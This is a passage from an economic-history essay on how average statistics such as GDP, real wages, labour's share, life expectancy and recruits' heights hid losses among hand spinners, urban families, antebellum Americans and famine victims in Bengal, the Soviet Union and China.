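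Part of his objection is to the arithmetic. Crafts recalculated output per worker using Allen's method and got a rise of 39 percent, where Allen had 46. Newer yearly estimates of output give 38 percent. He also pointed out that the 12 percent rise in wages comes from an index by the historian Charles Feinstein, and that Allen's own correction for prices raises it to 18 percent. With these revisions, output per worker rose about twice as much as wages, rather than almost four times as much.

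Crafts's figures for a longer period show that output per worker and real wages both grew slowly. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9 percent and real wages by 11.6 percent. By 1840 the gap had widened, with output per worker 43.9 percent above its 1770 level and wages 27.1 percent above theirs. By 1850 it had narrowed, with the two figures at 54.3 and 48.9 percent. Crafts plays down this gap, which is small over the full eighty years but lasted most of the working life of someone who started work in 1820.

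Other historians think that wages did much better. These are their estimates for the same sixty years as Allen's comparison:

| Real wage estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

On Gregory Clark's figures, wages grew faster than output per worker and there was no pause over the period as a whole. Clark and Feinstein disagree mainly about prices, and hardly at all about how much money people earned. For example, Clark first assumed that bread and flour took up 18.5 percent of a working family's budget, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while Feinstein used about 30 percent. Clark later raised his figure, but they also use different prices for bread. Crafts, like Acemoglu and Johnson, prefers the lower estimates of real wages. The evidence seems to favour those estimates, but 12 to 46.5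 percent is too wide a range to rely heavily on any single number.

The weavers were worse off whichever of these estimates is used. Their pay in money fell by almost 60 percent between 1806 and 1820, and no plausible price index shows prices falling enough to make up for it.

### Two kinds of real wage

Crafts's more important correction concerns labour's share, the part of national income paid to workers. Calculating that share requires a different kind of real wage.

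Suppose a mill worker earns 120 pence a week and the mill's cloth sells for 12 pence a yard. Her weekly wage is worth ten yards of cloth. If the price of cloth falls to 8 pence and her pay stays the same, her wage is worth fifteen yards. Economists call a wage measured in the employer's product the product wage, and hers has risen by half. But she spends most of her pay on food and rent. If those prices have not changed, her consumption wage, which measures what she can buy, has hardly moved.

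Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. The consumption wage describes a worker's standard of living. Labour's share depends on the product wage, as its definition shows:

labour's share = wL/(pY) = (w/p)/(Y/L),

where w is the average money wage, L the number of workers, p the price of everything the country produces and Y the amount it produces. The top of the last fraction is the product wage, and the bottom is output per worker.

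Allen had to use consumption wages for his main estimate because nobody had yet published a good yearly price index for British output. Crafts had one. He started from a share of 55.8 percent in 1800. By 1840 the product wage had risen by 34.2 percent and output per worker by 26.5 percent, so labour's share was

55.8 × 1.342/1.265 ≈ 59.2 percent.

The same calculation gives about 51 percent with the consumption wage, which rose by only 16.3 percent. Whether workers' share of income rose or fell depends entirely on which prices are used.

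The two kinds of wage moved apart because Britain exported a great deal of cloth at rapidly falling prices. A given quantity of British exports bought 44 percent fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801. Much of the benefit of the new machines therefore went to foreigners who bought cheap cotton. This helps explain why workers could buy little more than before even though they kept their share of national income.

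Allen had anticipated part of this criticism. He repeated his calculation using each year's prices, which avoids the problem, and still found that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But that calculation uses older estimates of national income, and most other evidence supports Crafts. Gregory Clark estimates that labour's share rose from 57.7 to 64.5 percent between 1800 and 1840. Allen himself, using tables of incomes by social class, later put it at 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846. Profits rose from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but in Crafts's figures nearly all of this increase came from a fall in landowners' share.

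### What labour's share would have missed

If Crafts is right, labour's share of income would not have revealed what happened to the hand spinners. He estimates that workers received 61.0 percent of income in 1770 and 60.7 percent in 1830, a few years before a third of the parishes reported little or irregular work for women. The share dipped to about 56 percent in between, but most of the fall came before 1780, when most hand spinners still had their work.

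Even perfect statistics would have shown little of the spinners' loss. Suppose that 15 of every 100 workers are spinners who each earn 10 pence a day, and the other 85 each earn 30. Total wages are 2,700 pence. If national income is 4,500 pence, labour's share is 60 percent. Machines then take over all the spinning, the spinners find no other work, and output stays the same. Wages fall to 2,550 pence and labour's share to 56.7 percent. If the other workers' wages then rise by 6 percent, labour's share returns to 60 percent, although 15 people in every 100 have lost everything they earned. Allen's and Crafts's estimates of labour's share in 1820 differ by more than 10 percentage points, far more than the 3.3-point fall in this example.

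Allen estimated the number of workers in 1760 by applying the proportion of the population who had work in 1801 to the earlier population. If women lost work between those dates, his figures could not show it. He also filled in missing years by interpolation and described the result as "artificially smoothed". These methods are reasonable for studying the growth of a whole economy, but they assume away the change that mattered most to the spinners. Crafts starts from Allen's estimate of labour's share, and the formula above can reflect lost jobs only if someone has counted the people still in work.

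Crafts acknowledges that machines ruined some workers. He calls their effect on handloom weavers devastating, and also cites the farm labourers who rioted in 1830 after threshing machines took away their winter earnings. But he mentions the mechanisation of spinning only as a benefit to weavers.

### What might have happened without industry

The best argument in favour of the averages is that they could have been much worse. Britain's population grew by 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770, and by 1.13 percent a year over the next fifty years. Crafts cites research suggesting that before industrialisation, the economy could support growth of just under 0.5 percent a year without a fall in real wages. By 1820 the population was about 35 percent larger than it would have been at that rate. The same research suggests that each additional 1 percent of population used to cut wages by about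 0.7 percent. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 25 percent. (If the effect compounds, the fall is nearer 19 percent.)

Real wages instead rose by 11.6 percent. By this estimate, the average worker in 1820 was between 38 and 49 percent better off than if the old economy had faced the same population growth. Similarly, when Allen ran his model without population growth, wages kept up with output and the pause disappeared. Rapid population growth may therefore have held wages down more than machines did, and banning the spinning mule might have left Britain much hungrier.

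However, the calculation assumes that the population would have grown just as much without industry. If industrial work encouraged people to marry earlier and have more children, the population would have grown less without it, and wages would have fallen less. The calculation also relies on a relationship between population and wages that historians estimated from a very different economy.

New kinds of work did appear. Allen's tables of social classes, which Crafts cites, show that the lower middle class grew from 253,000 families in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families. Some of the weavers' and spinners' children may have joined it. But the gains were uneven. Farm wages in the north rose relative to those in the south between 1770 and 1860, according to research that Acemoglu and Johnson cite. In the low-wage farming counties, where a wife's spinning had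 often kept a family off poor relief, losing that income left many families relying on the parish.

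## What output leaves out: health, working time and length of life

While English hand spinners were losing their work, many other people were working longer. The average working year grew from roughly 2,500 hours in 1760 to 3,200 in 1850, or from about 48 to 62 hours a week averaged over all 52 weeks. GDP rises when people work longer, and also when a farm labourer takes a better-paid job in a town where his children are more likely to die, because it measures what people produce and leaves out the time, health and years of life they give up to produce it.

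On Crafts's figures, output per worker was 54 percent higher in 1850 than in 1770. If hours rose by 28 percent over the same years, output per hour rose by only about 20 percent, and longer hours accounted for more than half of the growth in output per worker.

### Converting time and years of life into income

Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, combined income, life expectancy, working time and inequality into one index of how well English workers lived between 1760 and 1850. They drew on a method that the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow published in 2016. In its simplest form, the method gives a year of life the value

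u = b + ln c + v(h) − ½σ²,

where c is average consumption, v(h) is the burden of working h hours (a negative number), σ measures how unequal consumption is, and b sets how much it is worth to be alive at all. Multiplying u by life expectancy, e, gives the value of a whole life. The index is the multiple λ of 1760 consumption that would make a life then as good as a life in some later year. Writing 0 for 1760 and 1 for the later year, λ solves e₀(u₀ + ln λ) = e₁u₁, which gives

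ln λ = (e₁/e₀ − 1)u₁ + ln(c₁/c₀) + [v(h₁) − v(h₀)] − ½(σ₁² − σ₀²).

Every term on the right is now a percentage change in consumption, measured in log points, so the terms can be added. In an invented example, consumption falls by 11 percent, a loss of 11.7 log points. Hours also get longer, and workers would give up a tenth of their consumption to have the old hours back, which adds 10.5 log points to the loss. The inequality term is Lucas's ½γσ² with γ = 1, applied to differences between people instead of between years. If σ rises from 0.6 to 0.7, it adds another 6.5 log points.

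Meanwhile life expectancy rises from 35 years to 40, a gain of one-seventh. The formula multiplies this gain by u₁, the value of an extra year of life measured in years of consumption. If u₁ is one, the gain adds 14.3 log points, and people are 13 percent worse off overall. If u₁ is three, it adds 42.9 log points, and they are 15 percent better off. Whether an index of this kind shows a loss or a gain can therefore depend on a value judgement that historical records cannot settle.

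### Worse until 1800, better by 1850

Between 1760 and 1800, real wages in Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong's data fell by almost 0.3 percent a year. A five-year rise in life expectancy made up for that loss, but working hours and inequality also rose steeply. When these are included, welfare fell by about 0.3 percent a year, or 11 percent over the forty years. GDP per head rose slightly over the same period.

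After 1800, hours and inequality stayed high but stopped rising. Life expectancy stagnated, wages grew, and welfare improved by almost 0.7 percent a year. By 1850 welfare was 22 percent higher than in 1760, an improvement about a fifth smaller than GDP per head suggests. GDP is therefore a tolerable guide to the ninety years as a whole, but a bad one to the first forty, when it rose while workers' lives got worse and which many people born in 1760 did not outlive.

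Optimists about the Industrial Revolution, who argue that better production methods raised wages substantially after the Napoleonic Wars, can find support in the same index, which rises clearly after 1800. Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, adds that wages alone understate the improvement by 1850, because better health contributed more to it than higher material living standards did. An earlier version of the research, *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* (Gallardo Albarrán, 2016), was more favourable still. It found that welfare gains came almost entirely from health until the 1810s, and then mainly from wages. Health may have added at least as much to wellbeing as real wages did, even on the most optimistic estimate of wages.

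The two versions differ on whether life was getting better or worse before 1800, so the early decline is less certain than the overall gain. The decline depends on estimates of hours and inequality from a period with few statistics, and on the value assigned to a year of life. Other composite measures, such as the Human Development Index, show improvement in both periods, but they leave out working time and inequality, the factors that pull this index down.

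Some people may have chosen to work longer to buy more. The index allows for this by counting both the goods their extra income bought and the time they lost. It doesn't cover education, pollution or the effect of factory discipline on daily life. Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong suspect that including these would strengthen their view that workers' lives did not change substantially until after 1850. Their guess is reasonable for pollution, but they have not measured any of the three.

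### Life expectancy in the industrial towns

The index uses one life expectancy for the whole country, which hides very large differences between places. In *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate*, Szreter and Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy in towns of more than 100,000 people was only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s. They argued that conditions had recently become much worse in fast-growing industrial towns. Szreter blamed local politics, especially ratepayers' reluctance to spend on infrastructure, vaccination and housing.

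*Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020) found that these estimates relied on very few towns. The figure for the 1830s came only from Glasgow, and the one for the 1840s from Liverpool and Manchester, where life expectancies were put at 25.7 and 25.3 years. The Liverpool calculation used deaths from a single year. The Manchester calculation left out the rural parts of the registration district, which later figures included, so comparing the two exaggerated the recovery. Using the same boundaries for 1838–44, the 1850s and the 1860s, Davenport calculated that life expectancy in seven large towns averaged 33 years in each period. The towns were very unhealthy, but there was no sign of a special crisis that ended in the 1850s.

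Davenport (2021), in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, later published figures for whole cities, including more of their suburbs:

| Life expectancy at birth | 1838–44 | 1861–70 | 1891–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 40.4 | 41.2 | 46.1 |
| London | 36.7 | 37.7 | 43.7 |
| Sheffield | 36.1 | 35.5 | 41.6 |
| Bristol | 35.8 | 39.4 | 48.1 |
| Birmingham | 35.5 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
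| Leeds | 35.1 | 34.6 | 41.7 |
| Manchester | 29.8 | 32.3 | 38.3 |
| Liverpool | 28.3 | 28.7 | 37.5 |

A newborn in Liverpool could expect to live twelve years less than the national average, mostly because so many small children died there. In the central district of Liverpool, the rates for 1838–44 imply that 47 percent of children died before their fifth birthday, compared with 17 percent in a group of mostly rural Devon districts. The Liverpool figure is a little too high because some births there went unregistered. These deaths did not reduce GDP, because children that young had not yet produced anything.

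Even the average for a single town could hide large differences in death rates. Around 1840, the yearly death rate was 35 per 1,000 people in the urban parts of the Manchester district and 21 per 1,000 in its rural parts. London's fairly good average included rich, healthy suburbs.

### What the national average hid

National life expectancy stayed at about 40 years from the 1820s to the 1870s, while people were moving into towns faster than ever before. In 1801, 30 percent of the English population lived in towns of at least 2,500 people, and by 1851 more than half did. Suppose life expectancy is 32 years in towns and 44 in the countryside. If the share of people living in towns rises from 30 to 50 percent, the average falls from 40.4 years to 38. It falls even though neither place has become less healthy, because families that move from the country to a town lose years of expected life.

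The same arithmetic implies that survival must have been improving somewhere, because the actual average did not fall. The historian Robert Woods argued that the flat national figure therefore implied progress in the towns, and Davenport's evidence from earlier centuries supports this over the long run. In the mid-eighteenth century, between 30 and 40 percent of London babies died before their first birthday. Among London Quakers, who were relatively well off, life expectancy was as low as 21 years between 1700 and 1749. The worst industrial cities a century later did better than that. This supports the objection to Manheim that cities had been deadly long before factories, although a family that left a healthy village for a city still faced a higher risk of death.

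Some of the harm that towns did appeared in the statistics of other places. Tuberculosis, the leading cause of death among young adults, usually took months or years to kill, and many migrants who caught it in London seem to have gone home to their parishes, where relatives and poor relief could help them. In the 1850s, women aged 15 to 34 had surprisingly low death rates from the disease in London and extremely high ones in the mainly rural districts that sent many migrants there. But healthier people were also more likely to leave for London, which would have produced the same pattern.

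### Did industry make the towns deadlier?

Death rates among children aged one to four rose in the 1830s, but Davenport found the increase in rural areas too. Around the remote Devon parish of Morchard Bishop, for example, deaths rose from 48 to 86 per 1,000 children who had reached their first birthday. Child deaths also rose around mid-century in Stockholm, which had hardly grown, and in the Swedish countryside. Davenport's main explanation was that scarlet fever became more lethal around 1830 and milder again after 1870.

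Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends*, found this explanation "entirely unconvincing". They argued that scarlet fever had no significant recorded effect until the 1840s and was deadliest from the 1850s, at least a decade too late to explain the changes in urban death rates. They still credited the later improvement to public health measures. Davenport replied in *Nineteenth-century mortality trends* with new evidence that the disease was already a major killer of children by the late 1830s. She also repeated the life expectancy calculation using Szreter and Mooney's method and still found no dramatic fall in the 1830s and 1840s.

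Scarlet fever probably explains only part of the increase. In the eight places where Davenport could compare the years before and after 1837, the average death rate at ages one to four rose from 76 to 96 per 1,000, so about 21 percent of the later deaths were additional. The disease caused 7 to 9 percent of deaths at those ages in the three towns with early records, and 13 to 15 percent nationally in the 1850s and 1860s. Even if nobody had died of it in the earlier years, it would explain between a third and 70 percent of the increase. It explains much less of the gap between Liverpool and a Devon village.

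The death rates by city are the most reliable evidence of harm that GDP misses, because the law required people to register deaths from 1837 and the census counted the living. They show beyond reasonable doubt that people in some of the fastest-growing places had much shorter lives. Nobody has comparable figures for large English towns before 1838, so we can't tell from these rates whether industry had recently made those places deadlier.

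### Shorter Americans in a richer country

When historians lack good death records, they often use adults' height as a rough record of childhood conditions, because children who eat badly or are often ill tend to grow less. In 1979 Robert Fogel and colleagues reported that among Union (Northern) soldiers in the American Civil War of 1861–65, those born later were shorter. Later studies estimated that average height fell by about 1.25 inches between men born in the early 1830s and those born in 1860. Economists called this fall the "antebellum puzzle", after the Latin for "before the war", because average income grew by 60 percent between 1820 and 1860.

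The usual explanation is that food became more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and that poorer families gained little from growth. Towns and better transport may also have spread disease. If the usual explanation is right, many American children were eating less while the income curve was rising.

### How an army can shrink when the population does not

Almost all the height data come from people who ended up in an army, a prison or a school, and such people may not resemble everyone else. Suppose half the men born in 1830 are 66 inches tall and half are 70. An army that recruits equally from both groups will average 68 inches, the same as the population. Men born in 1850 have the same mix of heights, but by the time they grow up, the taller ones can earn more in civilian jobs, so three-quarters of recruits come from the shorter group. Recruits now average 67 inches. Because of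 this selection bias, a historian who has only the army's records will conclude that the population has shrunk by an inch.

The bias is easy to correct if it comes from something in the records. If men from cities make up 40 percent of recruits but only 20 percent of the population, historians can give each of them less weight. The bias is much harder to correct if it comes from something nobody wrote down, such as a childhood illness that left a man both short and unable to get a better job. It distorts the trend only if it changes over time, since a constant bias would make every generation look too short by the same amount.

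In *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017) argued that the army became less attractive as the economy grew, especially to tall and productive men, so the heights of recruits could fall even if those of the population did not. Average recorded heights fell in the United States, Britain, Sweden and the Habsburg monarchy, which had all relied on volunteers, but there was no large, lasting fall in Dutch, French and Italian records, which covered nearly every young man because of conscription. Bodenhorn and colleagues also collected 21 North American samples, with more than 230,000 people born between about 1830 and 1890. Weighted by sample size, the average fall was 0.12 percent, or about 0.2 centimetres.

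They then devised a test for selection. Men born in the same year who have finished growing should have the same average height whether they enlist at 24 or at 28. In almost all the samples they tested, the averages differed, so height affected who joined and when. The test can't show how much of the decline was caused by selection.

### The reply from the height historians

Komlos and A'Hearn (2019), in *Clarifications of a Puzzle*, objected to the choice of the 21 samples. Ten covered groups that nobody expected to get shorter, such as rich students, whose families could afford more expensive food, and enslaved people, whose owners had an interest in keeping them fed. Leaving these out roughly doubles the average fall in height, to 0.45 centimetres. The dates were a bigger problem. The puzzle concerns people born before the Civil War, and nutrition improved afterwards, so comparing 1830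 with 1890 hides much of the fall in between.

Komlos and A'Hearn agreed that the Union Army's recruits had changed during the war. Men who enlisted at the end were about two centimetres shorter than those who enlisted at the beginning, a decline that Benjamin Gould, who compiled statistics on the soldiers, had noted in 1869. But historians had long allowed for this by comparing men who enlisted in the same year. In these comparisons, men born later were still shorter, by between a quarter and four-fifths of an inch, although the small group who enlisted in 1863 did not fit the pattern well. They also found no statistically significant sign that selection had affected some birth years more than others.

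In an earlier paper, *The Decline in the Nutritional Status of the U.S. Antebellum Population*, Komlos and A'Hearn (2016) disputed the idea that good civilian wages kept tall men out of the army. They calculated that military pay, including enlistment bounties, rose by 39 to 66 percent relative to civilian earnings during the war. If pay had decided who joined, recruits should have become taller, but they became shorter. Early volunteers had accepted $13 a month when unskilled workers earned about a dollar a day, and many wrote home about preserving the Union. This is a good argument against pay as the cause of selection by height in wartime, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Komlos and A'Hearn suggest that taller men may have been more patriotic.

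The best evidence for a real decline comes from estimates of food intake and output. One estimate that Komlos and A'Hearn cite is that food intake fell by 9 to 14 percent. Another is that calorie output per person fell by 11 percent between 1840 and 1850, and protein output by 18 percent. These figures are reconstructed from incomplete records, but they don't depend on whether tall men joined the army.

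### How much of the decline was real?

Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tried to measure the bias and remove it. He used Union Army records for white, American-born men born from 1832 to 1846, and records of the peacetime army for those born from 1847 to 1860. He linked the recruits to their families' census entries and compared them with a random sample of the population. His model of a recruit's expected height is

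height of recruits = height of similar men in the population + Ω(p),

where p is the probability that a man with those characteristics enlists and Ω is the bias. If nearly all such men enlist, p is close to 1 and there is hardly any bias. If few do, the recruits may be very unusual.

To estimate Ω, Zimran needed a variable that affected whether men enlisted but not how tall they were. He used Abraham Lincoln's share of each county's vote in 1860 as an indicator of local political views. If otherwise similar recruits differ in height between counties where men were more and less likely to enlist, the difference shows how enlistment selected for height.

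The correction reduces the estimated fall in average height from 1.29 inches to 0.64 inches (1.6 centimetres), which is still statistically significant. The uncorrected figure overstated the decline mainly because the peacetime army, with worse pay and conditions, attracted shorter men than the Union Army had. This helps reconcile the two sides, because Komlos and A'Hearn's test covered only the Union Army, while much of the bias came from combining its records with the peacetime army's.

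The corrected figure assumes that the vote for Lincoln had no connection with height after accounting for family background and other recorded characteristics. That could be wrong if, for instance, his supporters lived in places with better food or less disease. Mroz has also argued that the method may fail if several unrecorded characteristics affected who enlisted. The best current estimate is still a fall roughly half as large as the traditional figure, and the food figures make it unlikely that the true fall was zero.

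The standard deviation of American men's heights is about 7 centimetres, so a fall of 1.6 centimetres would move a man of average height to about the 41st percentile. This is a modest change for one person, but it affected a whole generation while income per head was rising quickly. French and Swedish conscripts grew taller through most of the nineteenth century, even though more young children were dying in both countries around mid-century, so neither growth nor disease made the American fall inevitable.

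## Famine: when totals look adequate and averages count only survivors

People who die drop out of the next year's average for national income per head. Suppose 90 people in a village earn 110 each and 10 earn 20. Total income is 10,100 and the average is 101. If the ten poorest starve to death, total income falls by 2 percent, to 9,900. The average rises by 9 percent, to 110, although no survivor earns more than before.

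If a fraction m of the population dies, and the dead had earned r times the average, the average is multiplied by

(1 − mr)/(1 − m).

In the village, m is 0.1 and r is about 0.2, which gives 1.09. The average rises whenever the dead were poorer than average, provided the survivors earn as much as before. But even if the dead had earned nothing, a famine that killed 5 percent of the population would raise income per head by only 5.3 percent. This could offset a mild slump but could not produce decades of growth. Officials make a more dangerous mistake when they judge hunger by the total food supply, because people can starve in a place that has enough food.

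### How people can starve where there is food

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen wrote, "Starvation is the characteristic of some people not having enough food to eat". A shortage of food is only one possible cause. His analysis starts with what a person owns, which for a landless labourer is little more than the ability to work. A person's exchange entitlement is all the combinations of goods they could obtain by using what they own to produce things, trading it, or claiming a pension or other state benefits. If no combination includes enough food, they will starve unless somebody offers charity.

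For someone with only one thing to sell, the most food they can get is

F = q × p/p_f,

where q is the amount they can sell, p is its price and p_f is the price of food. For a labourer, q is days of work and p is the daily wage, so F falls if work becomes scarce, the wage drops or food becomes more expensive. A peasant who eats his own rice is exposed mainly to a bad harvest. Sen calls the peasant's loss a direct entitlement failure and the labourer's a trade entitlement failure. A sharecropper, who takes part of the crop as payment, is safer than a labourer on a fixed money wage when food prices soar, even if the two are equally poor in normal years.

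A bad harvest usually raises the price of food, but a boom that makes other people richer can raise it too. People who can't afford the higher price can starve without anyone breaking the law. Sen notes that in Bengal in 1943 people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was protecting.

### Bengal in 1943

Bengal was a province of British India, now divided between India and Bangladesh. An official commission put famine deaths at about 1.5 million, but Sen showed that the commission's own method gives about 3 million. Japan's conquest of Burma in 1942 had cut off rice imports from there, and that October a cyclone struck western Bengal, followed by floods and a fungal disease. The winter crop, which normally supplied nearly three-quarters of Bengal's rice, was 17 percent below the average of the previous four years.

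Sen added this crop to the spring and autumn crops of 1943 and to imports. On the official figures, the rice supply for 1943 was only about 5 percent below the previous five-year average, and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. He then corrected for known errors in the crop statistics, wheat imports, population growth and the late arrival of some food in 1943. His estimate of food per head was still nearly 7 percent higher than in 1941.

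Meanwhile, the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from about 7 rupees per maund (82 pounds) in December 1941 to 37 in August 1943. Wages lagged far behind. The log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district, which Sen compared with local rice prices, show what happened to an unskilled man's daily wage:

| Month | Daily wage, rupees | Pounds of rice it bought |
|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 5.3 |
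| September 1942 | 0.37 | 4.6 |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| February 1943 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| August 1943 | 0.62 | 1.7 |
| December 1943 | 0.69 | 4.2 |

In May 1943 a day's pay bought about enough rice for one working adult, with nothing left for a family. People who sold services or more expensive foods suffered too. By the summer a barber in the same district got less than a fifth as much rice for a haircut as in December 1941. Families also cut back on haircuts, fish and milk, so the people who sold them lost customers.

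Sen called the Bengal famine of 1943 a "boom famine". The government financed military construction partly by printing money, which raised demand for food. Farmers and traders held back rice because they expected prices to keep rising, and other provinces restricted exports to Bengal. In Calcutta, schemes for essential workers protected more than a million employees and their dependants. Most farm labourers had no guaranteed rations, and their wages rose far more slowly than the price of rice.

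The losses followed this pattern. In a 386-village survey led by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, 1.3 percent of peasant and sharecropping families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6 percent of farm labourers' families and 9.6 percent of fishing families. Fishing had become harder because officials, on military advice, had requisitioned and destroyed many boats to keep them from the Japanese.

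Surveys taken after a famine also tend to miss families in which nobody survived. A smaller study of five villages in Faridpur district counted them. In those villages, 40 percent of farm labourers' families were wiped out during 1943, compared with 15 percent of all families. Interviewing only survivors would have understated how much worse the labourers fared.

At the end of 1943 Bengal harvested the largest rice crop in its history. A chart of yearly rice production would therefore show a record in the year of the famine.

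### Was there really enough food?

Sen's account of who starved has held up better than his figures on food supply. According to Banglapedia's *Famine, 1943*, the official commission estimated that Bengal was short by about three weeks' supply, or roughly 6 percent. The estimate partly relied on an assumption that little rice was left over from earlier years. Sen objected that nobody had measured those stocks, and that average supply over the two or three years up to 1943 gave no reason to expect them to be unusually low.

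Bowbrick (1986), in *The causes of famine*, argued that Sen relied on unreliable statistics and that even these contradicted his conclusion. One of his objections is that if the total supply of food is normal but a third of the people get only half their usual amount, the others must eat 25 percent more than usual, or somebody must be storing the difference. A house-to-house search in June 1943 found too little rice to last until the next winter harvest. Bowbrick also points out that 1941 was a bad year for comparison, because Bengal had shortages and isolated outbreaks of famine that year, which relief measures contained.

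The historian Tauger argued in *The New York Review of Books* in 2011 that the harvest figures were only forecasts, and that plant disease had ruined much of the crop. At two research stations, yields often fell to a tenth of the previous year's, and the weather had favoured the disease across Bengal. Sen replied that the two stations covered only two of 27 districts. He had used the commission's corrected figures, and a separate study had also found higher yields per acre in 1942–43 than in 1940–41.

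Tauger and Sen both have a point. Data from two stations cannot establish the total harvest for a whole province. But the commission mainly corrected the area planted, and its yield estimates still depended on officials' judgement of how the crop compared with a normal one. Nobody had measured the 1942 harvest well enough to settle the argument.

Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, looked for evidence that did not depend on harvest statistics. If traders had been hiding huge amounts of rice, searches should have found it. District searches found a little over 300,000 tons, about twelve days' consumption, and Bengal's government said hardly any of it was surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July 1943, only 43 involved rice. After the good harvest at the end of the year, prices also fell less than one would expect if traders were releasing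 large hoards.

Ó Gráda concluded that Bengal had a real shortfall of unknown size, which it could have managed in peacetime. In normal years Bengal grew only about a pound of rice a day per adult, so it had little to spare. Other Indian provinces were supposed to send 370,000 tons in the year from December 1942, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. The British war cabinet refused to divert enough ships to make up the difference.

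This is a more convincing account of the food supply than Sen's, but his analysis of entitlements is still needed. The winter crop of 1942 failed worst in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths occurred in the east. When Ó Gráda compared 24 districts, the fall in farm output explained little of where death rates had risen most. Sen also clarified in 2011 that he thought supply had fallen far short of demand, even though supply had declined only slightly.

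The dispute matters for relief. Bowbrick warns that a government that wrongly assumes there is enough food may fail to import or ration it, whereas one that wrongly assumes a shortage will still take measures that help. Sen agreed that relief needs a large public supply of food, whatever caused the famine, but he complained that officials had looked for danger in the wrong figures. Around the end of 1942 the government estimated that all of India was short of 140,000 tons of rice and 650,000 tons of millet. The minister in London responsible for India reasoned that this was not catastrophic compared with a total cereal crop of 60 to 70 million tons, of which it was a little over 1 percent. In January the Viceroy, who governed India for Britain, asked Bengal to send rice to Ceylon even if Bengal itself went short. A total for all of India could not show whether the true shortfall in Bengal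 was 5 percent or 20.

### Growth through a famine in the Soviet Union

Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms from 1929 and took grain from them to feed the towns and pay for imported machinery. By most estimates, famine killed between 5 and 9 million people in 1932 and 1933, mainly in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia.

Soviet GDP per head rose by 80 percent between 1928 and 1940, or about 5 percent a year, according to *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012). The share of the labour force in farming fell from 74 to 54 percent, and machine-tool output grew twentyfold. In Maddison's yearly figures, output per head dips by less than 2 percent in 1932 and rises again in 1933, when most of the famine's victims died.

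The loss of population explains little of this growth. The Soviet Union had about 160 million people, so even 8 million deaths could have raised output per head by only about 5 percent. GDP kept rising mainly because it includes steel, electricity and machines as well as food.

Officials also hid the disaster. From 1933 they published estimates of the grain standing in the fields, before harvesting losses, which made the crop look much larger than it was. The government suppressed the 1937 census because it had found millions fewer people than officials had claimed. Overstating the population, however, makes output per head look smaller.

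Interpretations of Soviet growth differ. Allen argues in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* that the planned economy performed well, with rapid growth and rising consumption per head even in the 1930s, but that industry would have grown almost as fast without collective farming. If he is right about collective farming, the growth cannot justify the policy that led to the famine.

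Cheremukhin and colleagues reached a harsher verdict in 2013. They compared Stalin's economy with a projection based on Russia before the revolution, and estimated that his policies were as bad as a 24 percent cut in consumption from 1928 to 1940, but as good as a 16 percent rise after 1941. For a representative consumer born in 1928, the two almost cancel out, leaving a loss of 1 percent. This calculation leaves out political repression. Like Lucas's estimate of the cost of recessions, it also uses one representative consumer to stand for everyone, so it cannot show that some people starved in 1933.

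### How good harvests could make hunger worse in China

In 1958 the Chinese government launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and combine farms into huge communes. Under pressure to show success, local officials reported impossibly large harvests. The government announced 375 million tons of grain for 1958 and cut the figure to 250 million the next year. In later statistics it is 200 million. Officials who believed the early reports thought they could take far more grain from the countryside than it could spare.

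*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates that between 16.5 and 45 million people died in rural areas during the famine. Meng, Qian and Yared found that the food left in the countryside would have been enough, on average, to prevent a severe famine if people had shared it equally. They also found that death rates were higher in places that produced more food per head, but only in the famine years.

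Their explanation is that the state took a larger share from more productive areas and could not adjust its demands when harvests fell. An invented example shows how this works. People need 200 kilograms of grain each. One county normally grows 300 per head and must deliver 80, and another grows 240 and must deliver 20, so both keep 220. Both harvests then fall by a fifth, while the deliveries stay the same:

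| | More productive county | Less productive county |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest per head | 300 kg | 240 kg |
| Harvest after the fall | 240 kg | 192 kg |
| Delivery to the state | 80 kg | 20 kg |
| Food left per head | 160 kg | 172 kg |

The more productive county now goes hungrier. If the two counties have equal populations, together they still grow an average of 216 kilograms per head, which is more than anyone needs. Average output would show no emergency, and relief guided by a map of output would go to the wrong county first.

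China also shows that a catastrophe can be obvious in yearly GDP figures. In the official series, compiled later, output grew about 9 percent in 1959, barely changed in 1960, then fell 27 percent in 1961 and another 6 percent in 1962. The total fall was about 31 percent, as deep as the American fall of 1929–33.

The collapse in output came after the worst of the dying. The official death rate rose from 12 per 1,000 people in 1958 to 25 in 1960, then fell to 14 in 1961. Farm output was falling in 1959 and 1960, but industrial output was still growing and offset most of the loss in total output. People at the time could not have used the series anyway, because the government stopped publishing most statistics.

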